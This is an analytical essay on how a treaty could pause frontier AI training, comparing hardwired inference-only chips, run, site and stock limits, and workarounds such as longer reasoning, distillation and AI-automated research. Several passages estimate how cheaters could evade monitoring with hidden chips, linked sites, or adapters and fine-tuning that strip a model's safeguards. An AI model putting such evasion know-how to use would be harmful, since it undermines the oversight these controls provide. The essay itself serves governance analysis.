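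The most secure design makes the model part of the chip. The HC1, made by the Toronto company Taalas, permanently encodes the eight billion weights of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, in its transistors. It cannot run a different model. Taalas claims the chip generates about 17,000 tokens per second for each user, 74 times as many as an H200, but AI Central's *Hardwired* found no published independent tests. *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates* (2025), by researchers from the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the chipmaker Cambricon, proposes a similar design to save energy.

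Few customers want such chips today because developers replace their best models so often. Mint points out that a pause would solve this problem, since an approved model would remain current for years.

Model size is a more serious difficulty. The HC1's eight billion weights fill 815 square millimetres of silicon, close to the largest chip that current lithography machines can print in one piece. At the same density, a model with two trillion weights would need about 250 chips. A newer manufacturing process would reduce that number, but nobody has yet shown that the design works for a frontier model.

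The HC1 can also store adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that change a model's behaviour without altering its main weights. Developers would need something like this to correct faults in a model that may stay in service for a decade. But a user could train an adapter on a few ordinary GPUs and load it onto the chip, perhaps to remove the model's safeguards. A treaty would therefore need rules for adapters as well as models.

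Inference-only chips might also help an evader train a model on other chips. In reinforcement learning, much of the computing goes into generating attempts at a task. The evader could generate these on permitted chips and use hidden GPUs only to adjust the weights. A chip with fixed weights would be poorly suited to this, because it would keep running the old model as the new one changed. A programmable chip without a lock would be much more useful because it could load each new version.

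Krueger writes that inference-only chips could not advance frontier AI even if someone stole or smuggled them. The claim is most convincing for chips with a model built in, and less convincing for chips that rely on a lock or on weak arithmetic.

The old GPUs are a problem from the first day of the pause. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* lists conditions under which its author would trust inspectors to limit GPUs to inference, including that the chips' owner can account for more than 95% of their computation. The author knows of no prototype that meets any of them. Fithian agrees that the tools are unfinished but replies that they only need to detect cheating on the enormous scale of a training run like GPT-6 Astra's.

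### Why the authors think ten years is possible

The argument for a long pause relies on that scale. Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday concede in Mint that inspectors may never detect someone training a small model on one computer. But to go significantly beyond Astra, a cheater would need hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years, and would have to convince the world that the chips were being used for something else. Replacing the chips would be difficult because the treaty would also control new production.

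The limit's effectiveness would depend heavily on how many of the existing chips the census found, and even 99% might not be enough. Suppose that the pause begins with 30 million H100-equivalents in the world, somewhat less than two years of production at the 2026 rate. If governments missed 0.1% of them, or 30,000, even a group that controlled all the missing chips would need between two and a half and just over four years to repeat a run of Astra's estimated size. If governments missed 1%, the same run would take 96 to 154 days.

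Better training methods would also help a cheater. If the compute needed for a given ability kept falling threefold a year, then after three years the 30,000 missing chips could match Astra with a run of five to eight weeks. Over ten years, the same trend would reduce the compute needed almost 60,000-fold. Mint estimates that the pause could last a decade or more, but acknowledges that its length depends partly on how quickly training becomes more efficient.

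The pause would itself slow those gains by an unknown amount, because researchers test new methods on the kind of chips it would remove. Ten years seems plausible if progress depends mostly on large experiments, but much less so if researchers can find better methods on small machines.

### A plain halt and other plans for production

A simpler proposal would halt the production of AI chips. The website If Anyone Builds It, which accompanies the same book as the earlier treaty draft, describes how this could work. Factories would continue to make chips for phones and ordinary computers, and inspectors would check that they made no specialised AI chips. Existing AI chips could still run models such as ChatGPT under monitoring.

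A plain halt would not require anyone to design a chip that cannot train, so a government could begin it sooner. But the world would have no new chips for its growing use of AI. Owners would also have good reason to keep their old GPUs running for as long as possible, whereas they could replace them under the hardwired pause.

*The Closing Window* would instead let production continue and track each new chip to a monitored data centre. The table compares these plans with the AI Futures Project's stopgap.

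| Plan | New chips | Existing chips | Total capacity that could train |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Closing Window* | Continue, for monitored sites | Large clusters move to monitored sites | Keeps growing |
| AI Futures Project | Continue | Companies use them only for inference | Keeps growing |
| If Anyone Builds It | No AI chips | Run existing models under monitoring | Shrinks as chips wear out |
| Hardwired pause | Inference-only | Owners register them, then phase them out | Shrinks by plan |

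If the computing capacity that could be used for training keeps growing, a state that breaks the agreement needs less and less time to advance, a problem identified in *Agreements Have a Clock*. The chips would also be ready for use when the agreement ended. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) cites a warning from the AI Futures Project that this unused compute could then lead to very rapid progress. A halt or a hardwired pause would leave fewer such chips but cost the industry more.

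### The economic cost

At the 2025 price of about $30,000 per H100-equivalent, the US production expected in 2026 would be worth roughly $500 billion. The true value is probably lower because newer chips provide more computing per dollar. Even so, a plain halt would end one of the world's largest markets for manufactured goods and reduce investment in data centres.

AI users might not notice a shortage at first. If training takes about half of all AI computing, as UBS estimates, stopping training would free enough chips to double the capacity for inference. If use then tripled every year, the spare capacity would run out in less than eight months. More efficient software could delay this, but eventually companies would have to raise prices or ration access.

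Inference-only chips are meant to prevent this shortage. Krueger argues that they would allow a pause without wrecking the American economy. They might also make AI cheaper if the HC1's claimed performance carried over to larger models. The HC1 draws about 200 watts, according to AI Central, and needs neither HBM nor advanced packaging. The companies that supply HBM and packaging would therefore lose business even if the switch succeeded. If the halt began long before the new chips were ready, its effect until then would be the same as that of a halt with no replacement chips.

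A pause would also protect the companies that own the best existing models from new competitors. Mint warns that these developers could become "privileged monopolists" unless governments regulate them. The risk is greater when the chips contain a particular company's model, since customers would have to buy new hardware to switch to another.

The effect on other computing would probably be smaller. Scientists use AI chips to simulate the weather and physical systems, but If Anyone Builds It concludes from the growth in Nvidia's revenue that AI accounts for the vast majority of their use. Scientific users would have to rely on old chips, the proposed preserves or slower ordinary processors. Phones and laptops could become cheaper if memory makers moved production from HBM to ordinary memory. Gaming graphics cards would be a difficult case because they perform the same kind of arithmetic as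 AI chips, and people already use them to train small models. Banning them would affect many people who have nothing to do with frontier AI, but exempting them would give manufacturers a reason to sell more powerful AI chips as gaming cards.

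## The three limits applied to the same developer

Suppose a developer owns 100,000 H100-equivalents in a single data centre and wants to train a model with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about as much as Grok 4 took. At 10¹⁵ useful FLOP/s per chip, the cluster performs 10²⁰ operations a second. The run would take 5 × 10⁶ seconds, or 58 days, and would cost around $500 million at $3.60 per chip-hour.

A run limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would forbid this model. A site limit would delay it by between a week and several years. A freeze on the world's stock of chips would let the developer train it on schedule.

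### One limit at a time

Under the run limit, the planned run is 500 times too large. But the cluster could complete a run of the maximum permitted size every 10⁴ seconds (2.8 hours), or about 3,150 a year. Together, those runs would use about six times as much compute as the planned run.

The small models would not add up to a large one, but the developer could use them to compare thousands of methods and keep the best, so each new model at the ceiling could be better than the last. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) concludes that a ceiling on training compute would not pause AI development, even if it were lower than the compute developers commonly use, because data and algorithms would keep improving.

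The developer is unlikely to use all its chips this way. Renting 100,000 of them for a year would cost about $3.2 billion, a lot to spend on small models when the same chips could serve paying customers. The developer would probably keep some for experiments and move the rest to inference.

A site limit of 10,000 chips would make the developer split its cluster across ten sites, unless the treaty exempted existing data centres. Working alone, each site would take 19 months to complete the large run. If the limit were 1,000 chips, a single site would take 16 years.

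Nobody would start a 16-year run, because waiting for better methods would be quicker. If the compute needed for a given capability kept falling threefold a year, an equally good model would need only about a fifteenth of the compute after two and a half years, and a 1,000-chip site could then train it in about a year. The limit would delay the developer by about three and a half years. A developer with 10,000 chips would gain much less by waiting. Its best plan would be to wait six months and then train for eleven, which would finish two months sooner than starting immediately.

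Linking the sites would be faster still. Ten sites of 10,000 chips would finish in 64 days if the distance between them reduced their efficiency by 10%. A hundred sites of 1,000 chips would probably lose more efficiency, but they would still finish in 116 days if they lost half.

The site limit would hardly affect the developer's other work. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP would take 28 hours on 10,000 chips and 12 days on 1,000, but the sites could work in parallel and still complete about 3,150 runs a year. Researchers would wait longer for each result, which matters when they need one result to design the next experiment. About 50 H100s have enough memory to hold a model with two trillion weights, so even a 1,000-chip site could run many copies, and customers might notice no change.

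If governments froze the world's stock of chips, the developer could start the large run at once, but it would have to divert chips from other work. *Agreements Have a Clock* assumes that a company developing AI at full speed uses half its compute for capability research and 5% for safety research, which leaves 45% for customers. The run would take 116 days on half the developer's chips. To finish in 58 days, the developer would have to turn away every customer and stop all other research, or rent another 50,000 chips.

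Giving up customers would also bring diminishing returns. The same model assumes that quadrupling the compute for research only doubles its pace. If the developer moved all the chips that serve its customers to capability research, that research would speed up by about 38%.

The freeze would become an obstacle with the next generation of models. A run five times as large would take 289 days on all 100,000 chips. To keep it to 58 days, the developer would need 500,000 chips and have to get the other 400,000 from their current owners. Larger companies would have much more room. Google had roughly 3 million H100-equivalents in late 2025, according to *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, so 100,000 is about 3% of its total.

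The three limits would also differ in how they affect new companies. At about $30,000 per H100-equivalent, the developer's cluster is worth around $3 billion. Under a site limit, a new company could buy a site of the maximum size for $300 million if the cap were 10,000 chips, or $30 million if it were 1,000, though its established rivals would own many such sites. Under a run limit, every company could afford to train a new model at the ceiling, but only established companies would have larger models from before the treaty. A stock freeze would be hardest on new companies because every chip would already have an owner.

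The table assumes that all 100,000 chips are available for the large run or for the experiments.

| | Run limit of 10²⁴ FLOP | Site limit of 10,000 or 1,000 chips | Freeze on the world's stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large run (5 × 10²⁶ FLOP) | Forbidden | 19 months or 16 years on one site; 64 or 116 days on linked sites | 58 days |
| Small experiments (10²⁴ FLOP each) | About 3,150 a year | About 3,150 a year, but each takes longer | About 3,150 a year, with no growth |
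| Inference for customers | Continues and can grow | Continues and can grow | Continues, but competes with training for chips |
| New entrants | Can match new models but not pre-treaty ones | Can afford a full-size site | Must buy or rent chips from existing owners |
| Who bears most of the cost | Frontier developers, and users who want better models | Owners of large data centres | Chipmakers, and anyone who needs more AI chips |
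| Substitute left open | More runs | Longer or linked runs | A larger share of existing chips |

### Combining the limits

A run limit prevents the workarounds that the other two limits allow, because it counts all of a model's training, however long it takes and however many sites it uses. It also prevents a developer from collecting a larger share of the world's chips to train one enormous model.

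Adding a site limit would make cheating slower, but it would not change what the developer may train, since the run limit already forbids the large model. The forbidden run would take 19 months on an isolated 10,000-chip site, compared with 58 days on the original cluster, so inspectors who knew where the chips were but could not tell what they were computing would have more time to discover it. If the developer linked its sites to save time, the heavy traffic between them might reveal the run.

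A stock limit would keep cheating from becoming easier. *Agreements Have a Clock* assumes that computing power doubles every six months, even during a pause in training. At that rate, the developer would have 1.6 million H100-equivalents after two years and could complete the forbidden run in under four days. In the paper's example, a country six months behind needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that has stopped. Two years into a pause during which both keep adding chips, it would need only 5.74 months. These figures depend on assumed inputs, but the catch-up time falls because the supply of chips keeps growing, which a stock limit would prevent.

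The plan in *The Closing Window* lacks this protection, and Scher and colleagues' draft makes it optional. The draft's governing council could cap annual chip production at a level that replaces ageing chips and allows modest expansion, so that no state could stockpile chips and then leave the treaty.

Site and stock limits are weak without a run limit. The developer could link its ten sites and finish the large run in 64 days with the chips it already has. Counting linked sites as one would prevent that, but a single 10,000-chip site could still do the run in 19 months. Negotiators who did not want a run limit would also need to limit how long a site may train one model.

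None of the combinations would stop the developer from doing thousands of small runs. A stock limit would hold the number at about 3,150 a year. Without it, the number would reach about 50,000 a year after two years of the growth that *Agreements Have a Clock* assumes. To get the number below 3,150, a treaty would have to regulate how the developer uses its chips, as the AI Futures Project's inference-only rule and Scher and colleagues' approval requirement would. Even under the approval requirement, the developer could do a great many tiny experiments, because its cluster could finish an unapproved run of just under 10²² FLOP in 100 seconds.

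A treaty could also give each developer an annual allowance for all its training. With an allowance of 10²⁵ FLOP, the developer could train ten models at the ceiling, which would occupy its chips for 28 hours. Affiliated companies would have to share one allowance, because otherwise the developer could get more by splitting itself up.

Better methods would get round all of these limits to some extent, which is why Scher and colleagues' draft also restricts research.

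### What "moratorium" can mean

A "moratorium" on AI may mean a halt to new frontier training, new data centres or new chips. Senator Sanders' bill would stop new data centres. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) uses the word for a halt to chip production. In *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, Lord Hunt uses it for a halt to the development of superintelligence, which is closest to a halt to training. He wants the United Kingdom to lead the effort.

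Of the three limits, only a halt to training would interrupt the developer's run the next day. If a halt began on day 30, the chips would keep running existing models for customers, and researchers could continue with permitted experiments. Companies would also keep building data centres and making chips to fill them.

The developer is left with a half-trained model whose training has already used 2.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If the post-training limit of 10²³ FLOP in Scher and colleagues' draft applied to this model, the developer could train it for another 17 minutes. The developer could presumably also release the model as it was, since the draft lets pre-treaty models remain in use.

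Anthropic tried a small version of this in 2026. It postponed pre-training its next generation of models from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, but continued its smaller-scale research (Exame, *Dona do Claude adia treinamento da próxima geração de IA*, 2026). Amodei expects that research to make up for some of the lost time, but far from all of it (UA.News, *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development*, 2026). In six weeks, the imaginary developer could complete about 360 runs of 10²⁴ FLOP on the chips it had set aside for its large model.

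Anthropic also announced a trial rule that none of the three limits would impose. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use that model for research on making future models more capable (Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*). This rule restricts a use of inference that a halt to training would still allow.

If governments halted new data centres on day 30 instead, the developer would still finish its model on schedule, four weeks later. Chipmakers would keep delivering, and the developer could put the new chips in its existing building unless the law also banned upgrades. Its 100,000 H100s need about 150 MW, which is enough to power 75,000 Blackwell chips that could repeat the run in 31 days.

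Chips that did not fit could go abroad or into storage until the moratorium ended. Finke reports that the fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build, and that the fastest planned one-gigawatt (1,000 MW) site should take 12 months. A company with chips in storage might therefore make up much of the delay within a year of resuming construction.

A halt to new chips would also let the developer finish its run. Existing data centres would keep operating, and builders could complete new ones while stocks of existing chips lasted. The effect would come later but could be very large, because Feith (2026) cites an estimate of 2026 US chip production that is about 170 times the developer's whole cluster. According to Scher and colleagues, existing chips would also wear out or become obsolete, typically within a few years.

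Barnett and colleagues think that a halt to chip production might delay dangerous AI by decades, even if governments did not control existing chips or restrict research. They stress that the halt would have to begin soon, because their argument assumes that the world does not yet have enough chips to build a dangerous system. In 2025 they expected the world's AI computing power to grow tenfold within two years.

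Existing chips allow training runs far larger than today's frontier runs. Training one model for a year on 3 million H100-equivalents, about as many as Google had in late 2025, would use roughly 9.5 × 10²⁸ operations. That is 24 to 38 times the estimated compute of GPT-6 Astra. A halt to chip production alone would therefore delay dangerous AI for decades only if building it took more compute than this, or if no owner were willing to commit so many chips to one model.

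## What could continue under a ban on large training runs

A ban on large training runs would leave companies with every model they had already trained, and developers know several ways to get more out of a finished model. They can let it reason for longer, give it tools or have many copies work together. They can also train it further at a small fraction of the original cost, or use its output to teach another model. Existing models might take over AI research and find methods that make large runs unnecessary.

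### Longer reasoning

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, so it can try an approach, detect a mistake and start again. Each extra token takes about two operations per weight. A developer can also run the model on the same question many times and keep the most common answer, or one that passes an automatic check.

DeepSeek's 2025 report on R1 tested an experimental version, R1-Zero, on a mathematics contest for American school students. R1-Zero solved 71% of the problems with a single answer each, and 87% when DeepSeek took the most common of 64 answers. In *s1* (2025), Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues instead made a model reason for longer. Whenever the model was about to stop reasoning, their program added "Wait" and the model continued. Its score on the same contest rose from 50% to 57%, only two more problems out of 30, and then levelled off.

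Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, cites estimates that ten times as much inference often helps about as much as three to ten times as much pre-training. He suggests a rule of thumb within that range:

**effective powers of ten = powers of ten of pre-training + 0.7 × extra powers of ten of inference**

If a developer trained a model at the draft treaty's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP and ran it with 10,000 times the usual inference compute, by this rule it would perform like a model trained with about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, slightly more than Grok 4's training compute.

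That could be true only for some tasks. Extra reasoning helps most when a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming, or when the task would take a person a long time. Ord also warns that many techniques reach a plateau that more inference cannot overcome. But developers have been raising that plateau. OpenAI's o3 model made use of 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini, the company's smallest reasoning model at the time.

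Limits on training runs and post-training would not restrict how long a model reasons, because longer reasoning doesn't change the model's weights. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) finds that the compute thresholds in the EU's AI Act, the revoked American executive order and the UK's voluntary code also exclude inference.

### Tools and teams of agents

A language model on its own only produces text. Developers connect it to a program, often called a scaffold, that carries out the model's requests to search the web or run code and returns the results. The scaffold can also store notes, so the model can work on a task for hours.

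*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), an early attempt to measure the benefit, expressed it as the extra training compute that would have produced the same improvement. One of its examples was Toolformer, a small model with access to a calculator, a search engine and three other tools. Depending on the task, matching the improvement from the tools would have taken anywhere from no extra training compute to more than 20 times as much. Teaching the model to use them took about 10¹⁹ FLOP, a thousandth of the amount that would need approval under the draft treaty.

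xAI published a more recent comparison when it released Grok 4 in July 2025. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult questions written by experts, the model scored about 25% without tools and 39% with them. Part of this gain came from training, since xAI had taught Grok 4 to use tools through reinforcement learning. A version in which several agents worked on each question in parallel scored 44%.

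In a typical team of agents, one agent divides up the task, others work on the parts, and the first combines their results. Anthropic reported in June 2025 that such a team did 90% better than a single agent on the company's own test of research tasks. The team used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat. On a separate test of web browsing, the number of tokens explained 80% of the variation in performance, so much of a team's benefit may come from using more inference.

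Scaffolds are ordinary software, and people can improve them on a laptop. The training limits would affect them only if a developer wanted to train a model heavily for a new scaffold. A treaty could restrict scaffold research, but a rule that did so would be hard to write without also covering much of the software industry.

### Reinforcement learning and distillation

A post-training limit has more effect on reinforcement learning. DeepSeek made R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning to its existing model V3, which raised the share of contest problems solved with a single answer from 16% to 71%. The company later disclosed that this training took about 198 hours on 512 H800 chips, which have the same arithmetic speed as H100s. At the rate assumed throughout, that comes to about 3.6 × 10²³ FLOP, above the draft treaty's post-training ceiling of 10²³. The true figure is probably lower,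 because chips are less efficient when they generate text, and it could be on either side of the ceiling.

The limit would therefore rule out much larger efforts of this kind, provided that inspectors noticed when a developer split one into several smaller runs. Reinforcement learning is also fairly easy to spread over several sites because, according to *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025), its chips need to exchange weight updates less often than in other training.

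Distillation takes much less computation. DeepSeek used R1 to produce most of a set of 800,000 examples and trained a 32-billion-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba on them. The smaller model then solved 73% of the contest problems, compared with 47% when DeepSeek trained it with reinforcement learning instead. If the examples averaged 5,000 tokens and DeepSeek went through them twice, the training took about 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOP.

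Muennighoff and colleagues needed only 1,000 examples, with reasoning written by a Google model. They trained a similar Alibaba model on these examples for 26 minutes with 16 H100s, using at most 2.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Its score rose from 27% to 50% before they added any forced reasoning. The draft treaty would leave clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored.

Both projects used well under 10²² FLOP, the threshold below which the draft requires no approval. A treaty could make such projects illegal by counting the larger model's training towards the total, as the EU does. But inspectors would rarely detect a half-hour training run on a cluster they did not monitor.

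Distillation mostly spreads abilities that a larger model already has, so by itself it would not take developers far beyond the frontier, but alternating it with longer reasoning could. Ord describes how DeepMind trained its Go program, AlphaGo Zero, this way. The program's neural network suggested moves, and a search through possible continuations improved on them. DeepMind then trained the network to predict the results of the search, which made the next search better. The cycle repeated after every 25,000 games.

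After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero had overtaken the version of AlphaGo that beat the champion Lee Sedol. After 40 days its Elo rating was 5,185, compared with 3,739 for the earlier version. Even without search, the final network played at about the level of a human professional.

Ord thinks a similar cycle might work for language models, but that it might also stall quickly or work only in fields such as mathematics. A business plan is harder to score than a game of Go, which has fixed rules and a clear winner. The draft treaty's post-training ceiling would apply to each round of training but not to the inference between rounds, so developers could do much of the work outside the limit.

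### Existing models that do AI research

Using AI models to do AI research could weaken a training ban without violating the ban's terms. The models work through inference, which the ban allows, and the methods they discover could make training runs below the compute limit produce more powerful models. It is hard to establish how much of this research AI already does, because most of the figures come from AI companies.

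Anthropic has published an index of how much of its AI research and development its model Claude performs. The scale runs from 0, for work without AI, to 5, for work without human involvement. At level 4, Claude "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that the share of work at this level rose from less than 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, where AI at least collaborates, and none of the measured areas had reached level 5. About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform.

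Anthropic based the index on internal records such as Slack messages and used its own models to make the ratings. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges that the industry has no standard method and that using AI to judge AI's work carries risks. The index also measures who does the work, not how much faster it gets done.

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern". The company uses this term for a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, while people direct it and choose the priorities. A person had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that its agents completed successfully. OpenAI aims to have a fully automated researcher by March 2028.

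AI systems do best on research with a clear measure of success. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic project in which Claude proposed and tested ideas for an open problem in AI safety. Claude scored 97% on the project's measure of improvement, compared with 23% for two human researchers in a similar amount of time (five to seven days). *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that goes from an idea to a finished paper. One of the system's papers passed peer review at a conference workshop in 2025 (Vector Institute, *The AI Scientist*, 2026), although workshops are less selective than the main conferences.

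Open-ended research has proved harder for AI agents. *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* (Buntz, 2026) reported a failure in July. One way to test this ability is to give an agent the central question of a good unpublished paper and ask the paper's authors to grade the result. This method does not rely on overworked peer reviewers, but it is slow, so the evidence covers few cases.

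Automating AI research has not yet clearly made AI improve faster. Anthropic's benchmarking suggests that its Mythos models of 2026 began a steeper trend, but Fist and colleagues point out that Epoch AI's independent measurements showed no recent acceleration as of August 2026. Epoch AI did find faster progress after April 2024, long before Claude led a noticeable share of Anthropic's research.

One explanation is that speeding up part of a process leaves the rest as slow as before. If writing code takes half of a project's time, making it instantaneous only doubles the project's speed. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that reviewing code has become the bottleneck at Anthropic, because people still do it. However quickly an agent can design experiments, running them still requires chips. Fist and colleagues think that if computing power is scarce or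 new ideas become harder to find, even full automation might do no more than sustain the current rate of progress.

A training ban would worsen the shortage of chips for large experiments, which is a reason to expect slower research. But it would also leave companies with idle chips that they could use to run more research agents. If small experiments can produce useful discoveries, the ban might shift effort towards the research that would undermine it.

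Scher and colleagues would restrict such research, partly by interviewing researchers and protecting whistleblowers. *The Closing Window* notes that rules for human researchers would be far less effective if AI could do their work. A treaty might require developers to train their models to refuse AI research, but Ansari finds that fine-tuning can remove safeguards built into a model. The distillation examples show that a run too small to need approval can change a model's behaviour considerably.

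### Why inference is harder to restrict than training

Barnett and colleagues suggest that governments might need separate powers to restrict training, post-training and inference. Which matters most depends on when governments act. Before a dangerous model exists, it may be enough to prevent anyone from training one. Once one exists, further limits on training would do little about it, and governments would have to control who runs it and for what purpose.

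Stopping people from running models would be much harder than stopping large training runs, mainly because a model needs far fewer chips to run than to train. *The Closing Window* estimates that a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but can run on only a few. The weights of a leading open model take up about one terabyte and would fit in the memory of 16 H100s, so the model could run on a cluster that the draft treaty would leave unmonitored.

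Ordering a company to delete the model would not solve the problem. Training spreads copies of the weights over many chips, and developers save more copies along the way. An empty server would not prove to inspectors that nobody had kept another copy, and one terabyte of weights fits on a portable drive. *The Closing Window* calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem. Even perfect storage records might not be enough, because someone could reconstruct the weights from physical signals such as a chip's power use. The developer would be in the best position to do this, since it has access to the hardware.

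Governments would therefore have to monitor inference for as long as the danger lasted. Inspectors could look for prohibited work, such as designing a biological weapon, or check that chips ran only approved models. Barnett and colleagues rate the technology for tracking chip shipments and setting compute thresholds as ready. They give their lowest rating, which means that no working prototype exists, to monitoring through software or mechanisms built into the chips, and to monitoring consumer hardware.

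Ansari is more optimistic about commercial technology, finding that 15 of 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict inference already have a technical basis in products that major providers use. But for those ratings he assumes a cooperative provider and users with limited skill. He rates none of the 20 as adequate against a highly capable state that runs the models itself, the case a treaty between rivals has to address. Monitoring inference also intrudes more on privacy, because it can reveal what individuals ask.

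### Aguirre's double limit

In *How to not build AGI*, part of his *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre proposes limiting inference as well as training. He would cap the total computation behind any output of an AI model at 10²⁷ FLOP, and the speed at which the model runs at 10²⁰ FLOP/s. Developers would have to report models above 10²⁵ FLOP or 10¹⁸ FLOP/s.

He accepts that computing power is an imperfect measure of what a model can do, but argues that it suits a hard limit because officials can measure and verify it. He would enforce the limits partly through the chips. A chip could be designed to connect only to chips on an approved list, or to stop after a set number of operations until a regulator renewed its permission. Since few companies make these chips, he expects most businesses and computer users would notice little change.

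The appendixes to *Keep the Future Human* explain that the first ceiling covers data preparation and inference as well as all training, which makes it broader than a normal limit on training runs. If a developer trained a model with 10²⁶ FLOP, it could use up to 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP on a single answer, which would take 104 days at the maximum speed. When one model's output helps to train the next, the first model's total counts toward the second's. A series of models that improved one another, as in the AlphaGo Zero cycle, would therefore eventually reach the ceiling.

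However, the count stops wherever a person has made a significant change to the input. Without this exception, any work that built on AI-written text would have an enormous total. But a company could try to reset the count by having its staff edit the data between rounds, so regulators would need a strict definition of "significant".

Aguirre's training limit of 10²⁷ FLOP was more than anyone had used to train a model when he chose it. GPT-6 Astra probably used 2.5 to 4 times as much, so his rules would now prohibit using it as well as new training runs of that size. His speed limit of 10²⁰ operations a second is much looser. A model with two trillion weights performs about 4 × 10¹² operations per token, so it could produce 25 million tokens a second within the limit. That is enough for 250,000 agents writing 100 tokens a second each, more than eight times the number of agents on Anthropic's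 platform.

At these levels, the double limit would do little to stop existing models from doing AI research. Aguirre intends it mainly to prevent runaway development of superintelligence, and concedes that a compute limit is unlikely to prevent dangerous AGI unless it is quite low. He relies more on licensing and on strict legal liability for highly capable, general and autonomous systems to address AGI. He acknowledges that faster chips would bring ever smaller clusters under the rules.

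Ord points out that a training threshold identifies dangerous models, whereas a threshold that includes inference depends on how people use them, so a model that is legal to use for a short question could be illegal to use for a long one. He suggests a lower training threshold for models that have learned to benefit from extended reasoning, although this would complicate the rules.

### How many chips these methods would need

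Ord and Ansari both conclude that inference scaling seriously weakens rules based on training compute. *The Closing Window* agrees that it might, but suggests that reaching dangerous abilities through inference could take so much computing that it would require large clusters, which inspectors would already be monitoring.

The hardware needed to get extra ability from a model by using more inference depends on how often someone needs that ability. A model with 91 billion weights, about the best size for a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP, uses about 1.8 × 10¹⁴ operations to write an ordinary answer of 1,000 tokens. Using 10,000 times as much inference raises this to 1.8 × 10¹⁸. Sixteen H100s could do that in about two minutes at the rate assumed for training, or ten minutes if they were a fifth as efficient, which is more realistic for generating text. Someone who wanted help with one dangerous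 problem could therefore use a cluster too small for inspectors to monitor. A company that wanted to answer a million such questions a day would need between 21,000 and 105,000 H100s, depending on which of those rates applied.

Automated research is somewhere in between. A hidden cluster of 16 H100s could run 8 to 40 agents at 100 tokens a second each, using a model of two trillion weights compressed to fit into memory. To match Anthropic's 30,000 agents, a cheater would need 12,000 to 60,000 chips, plus more for the experiments. The agents would not need fast connections to one another, so the cheater could spread the chips over hundreds or thousands of small sites. Hiding that many chips from a census would be difficult but not impossible, since a census that missed only 0.1% of the world's chips could overlook them.

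Tracking chips could therefore make large secret research programmes difficult, though it would not prevent small ones. But a company might not need to hide any chips to do automated research on a large scale. It could run its research agents in a declared data centre alongside its normal business, because the treaty would allow inference there. The AI Futures Project's rule that companies may run models only for outside customers would forbid this, but inspectors would have to distinguish customers' work from the company's own research. A list of approved models would not help them, because a model that writes good software for customers can also write software for AI research, so they would have to see what the model was working on.

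## How long a fixed limit would hold, and what happens when it ends

If people or AI models continue research under a training ban, a fixed limit gets weaker every year. How long it would hold depends on how quickly methods improve, and estimates of that rate differ widely.

### Calculating how long a ceiling lasts

Suppose that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of g each year. A model that takes F FLOP today would then take F / gᵗ after t years. Setting this equal to the ceiling, C, gives the time until a permitted run can match the model:

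**t = ln(F / C) / ln(g)**

Here ln is the natural logarithm. Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is 500 times the ceiling in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, and ln(500) is about 6.2. If g is 3, ln(g) is about 1.1, so a permitted run could match Grok 4 after 5.7 years. The table shows the same calculation for faster rates, for GPT-6 Astra and for a ceiling of 10²⁵ FLOP.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Years to match Grok 4 (ceiling 10²⁴) | Years to match GPT-6 Astra (ceiling 10²⁴) | Years to match Grok 4 (ceiling 10²⁵) |
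|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 5.7 | 7.1–7.5 | 3.6 |
| 6× | 3.5 | 4.4–4.6 | 2.2 |
| 16× | 2.2 | 2.8–3.0 | 1.4 |
| 60× | 1.5 | 1.9–2.0 | 1.0 |

The draft treaty would leave Grok 4 in use, so a new model that only matched it would add little danger. The date when permitted runs could match it matters because they could surpass the old models from then on. Calculating when they could produce a dangerous system would require setting F to the amount of compute such a system needs with today's methods, but nobody knows that amount. If F were 10³⁰ FLOP, a ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP would hold for 12.6 years at the slowest rate in the table and 3.4 years at the fastest.

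### Where the rates come from

The 3× figure comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues. They collected more than 200 results from models published between 2012 and 2023, all tested on how well they predicted two standard collections of English text. They then fitted a version of the loss formula in which methods improve over time. The compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, a fall of 2.8× a year. The 95% confidence interval is 5 to 14 months, so even by this one study, a permitted run might match Grok 4 after anywhere from 3.7 to 10.5 years.

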